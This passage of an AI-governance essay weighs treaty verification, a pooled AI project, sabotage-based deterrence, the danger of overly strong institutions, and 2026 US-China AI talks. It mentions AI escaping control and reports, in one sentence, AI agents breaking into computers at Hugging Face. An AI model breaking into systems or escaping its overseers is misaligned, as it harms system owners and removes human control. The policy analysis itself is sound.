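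States might also hide chips in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether they could put chips on the sea floor and whether others would notice the heat and noise. Nobody had seriously investigated this before, which shows how young the field is.

The ban on research makes up for some of these weaknesses. With current AI methods, a secret training run slightly above 10²⁴ operations would produce something like the models of early 2025, which did not cause a catastrophe, but with better methods the same run could produce something far more dangerous. Verification is therefore most likely to work if states can prevent new methods as well as large data centres, although new methods are much harder to detect.

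### One joint project

States that don't want to give up powerful AI could have the leading developers pool their staff, chips and models in a single project. The members would no longer be competing with each other, so none would gain by skimping on alignment. The project could therefore use an inefficient alignment method, check its work thoroughly and stop if something went wrong.

How slow its method can be depends on who is left outside. Using Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long rivals would take to catch up, and 26 weeks of work at full speed as before, the limits are roughly these:

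| Members of the project | Nearest outsider | Lead | How many times longer the work can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Another company | 7 weeks | 1.27 |
| All American developers | A Chinese company | 6 months | 2 |
| All American and Chinese developers | The next country | 2 years | 5 |

Even the largest project could not stay ahead while taking ten times as long as its rivals unless it also slowed them down, for example by keeping chips from them. It would then have to make its aligned AI efficient, or prevent rivals from building unaligned AI, before its lead ran out. A joint project can therefore compensate for a moderately large efficiency gap for a few years, but it can't by itself compensate for a permanent tenfold one.

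A small country staying out of an American project matters little, but if China stays out, two well-funded blocs remain and may be more hostile to each other than the companies were. In the race model, merging five teams into two while doubling their enmity from 0.5 to 1 lowers the chance of disaster only from 60 to 50 percent.

The research group Forethought compared one Western AGI project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the projects would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought was unsure whether this would calm or intensify the race with China, or whether it would make the models easier to steal. It leaned against a merger, mainly because a single project would concentrate so much power and make an AI-enabled coup easier.

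Giving several governments control of the project would reduce this danger, but they might quarrel about what the AI should do. If one left with a copy of the best model, it would start level with the others, and the race would resume at a more dangerous stage.

A merger also doesn't give anybody the knowledge to align AI. Scher and colleagues argue against a merger as a first step because an international body would know no better than a company how to build a safe superintelligence. They would consider a closely monitored global project later, as part of the conditions for ending the halt they propose. That order seems right if nobody can build aligned AI, but a joint project looks much more attractive if somebody can and it is just expensive.

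### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that doesn't depend on a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt, because they would be at its mercy if it succeeded and might all die if the AI escaped control. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training and, if necessary, bomb the data centres. Because every state expects sabotage, all should be deterred from trying.

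A wider gap makes the threat more believable. A country would not risk war because its rival's AI was 1 percent more efficient, but it might if the rival was about to become ten times as productive. Deterrence therefore gets stronger in the situation where fines and norms fail. It also doesn't require states to trust each other, and no state can escape the threat by refusing to sign an agreement.

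But the threat of sabotage deters only what rivals see as a bid for power. If Birch uses unaligned AI to do office work at a tenth of the usual cost, rivals are unlikely to sabotage it. Unaligned AI could spread through the economy this way for years without provoking any government to use force.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that mutual sabotage would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but states can't easily tell how close a rival is to superintelligence or whether sabotage would stop that rival. Progress can also come from new ideas, which a state would miss if it only counted data centres. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

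The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable if the prize is large. Suppose dominance would improve a state's position by 100 and a sabotaged attempt would worsen it by 20. The state should make the attempt unless it thinks sabotage has more than an 83 percent chance of succeeding. Rivals also have to choose the right moment, because they may start a war over ordinary research if they strike too early, and the project may already have copied its AI elsewhere if they wait too long.

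In nuclear deterrence, states mostly threaten to respond to an attack, whereas here the rival strikes first, perhaps on evidence that its target disputes. The target may also have nuclear weapons, and a damaged project can rebuild, so its rivals may have to attack repeatedly. This arrangement could last while the great powers remain roughly equal and their data centres remain exposed, but it would stop working once a state could bury its chips, disperse them or defend them with better AI. The great powers could probably stop a small country that ignored their threats. If a great power ignored them, the others would have to choose between war and giving in.

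Sabotage looks more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. With a limit such as 10²⁴ operations, every state would know what its rivals will not tolerate, and inspections would give states better evidence before they acted. Scher and colleagues' treaty ends in the same kind of threat, but only after diplomacy and sanctions. Deterrence also only delays dangerous AI, and somebody still has to use the time to make aligned AI work. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

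### The danger of institutions that are too strong

To stop anyone from exploiting a tenfold advantage, an institution must be able to find small violators quickly and overrule companies and countries. Its officials could use the same powers for other purposes. Under the MIRI treaty, governments would track chips and question AI researchers, and a government could accuse its critics of doing forbidden research. The United States and China could also use their control over chips to keep poorer countries dependent on them.

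Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse. If a company builds an aligned superintelligence, they expect one to ten people to control it, and those people might become impossible to remove. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, dividing them among several countries and making their use transparent.

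The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly close. If it is thirty years away, people would live under the surveillance for thirty years before it prevented anything. On the other hand, the ban on research might make some surveillance unnecessary by slowing improvements in methods. If methods kept improving threefold each year, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to one within about two and a half years, and governments would soon be inspecting people's home computers.

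The treaty could also become permanent. New decisions by the Executive Council need the agreement of both the United States and China. This makes sudden abuses harder, but either country could probably refuse to relax the limits even if aligned AI was ready. An expiry date would prevent this, but the treaty might then lapse while AI was still dangerous. States could instead let only the most intrusive powers expire, such as those over researchers, and keep the limit on large training runs until they voted to end it.

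Whether such a treaty is worth the risk depends on the size of the efficiency gap. If it lowers the chance of extinction from 10 to 2 percent but adds a 5 percent chance of permanent worldwide tyranny, it is worth having unless the tyranny would be more than 1.6 times as bad as extinction. If aligned AI is nearly competitive, so that the treaty lowers the chance of extinction only from 3 to 1 percent and adds the same risk of tyranny, it is worth having only if the tyranny would be less than 0.4 times as bad. These numbers are invented, but they show why strong institutions are a poor remedy for a small gap. Carlsmith had a similar fear about whoever would have to suppress his locusts. Research that makes aligned AI more efficient also reduces how much power anyone needs to hold over everyone else.

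### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

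In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that to prepare for the channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

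Before Trump's trip to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share good practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

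This agreement is not very firm. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains it. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's own account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. It also says that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans, so the idea is not entirely new. Neither government has explained how the new agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both sides keep it, it does not limit the AI that companies may train or sell.

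Meanwhile, competition over chips has intensified. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead, and that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own. A separate Chinese chip industry would give inspectors much more to watch and could make a future treaty harder to verify, because Scher and colleagues' plan for tracking chips relies on very few companies being able to make them.

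Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the United States and China can manage for now. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so both sides are reluctant to slow down. But he thinks the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

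The staged version of Scher and colleagues' plan begins with confidence-building and transparency measures like these, because arms control agreements have usually developed that way. A later stage would require each country to let inspectors into its data centres. The September announcements on AI mention neither inspections nor limits on training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they also have to settle a tariff dispute.
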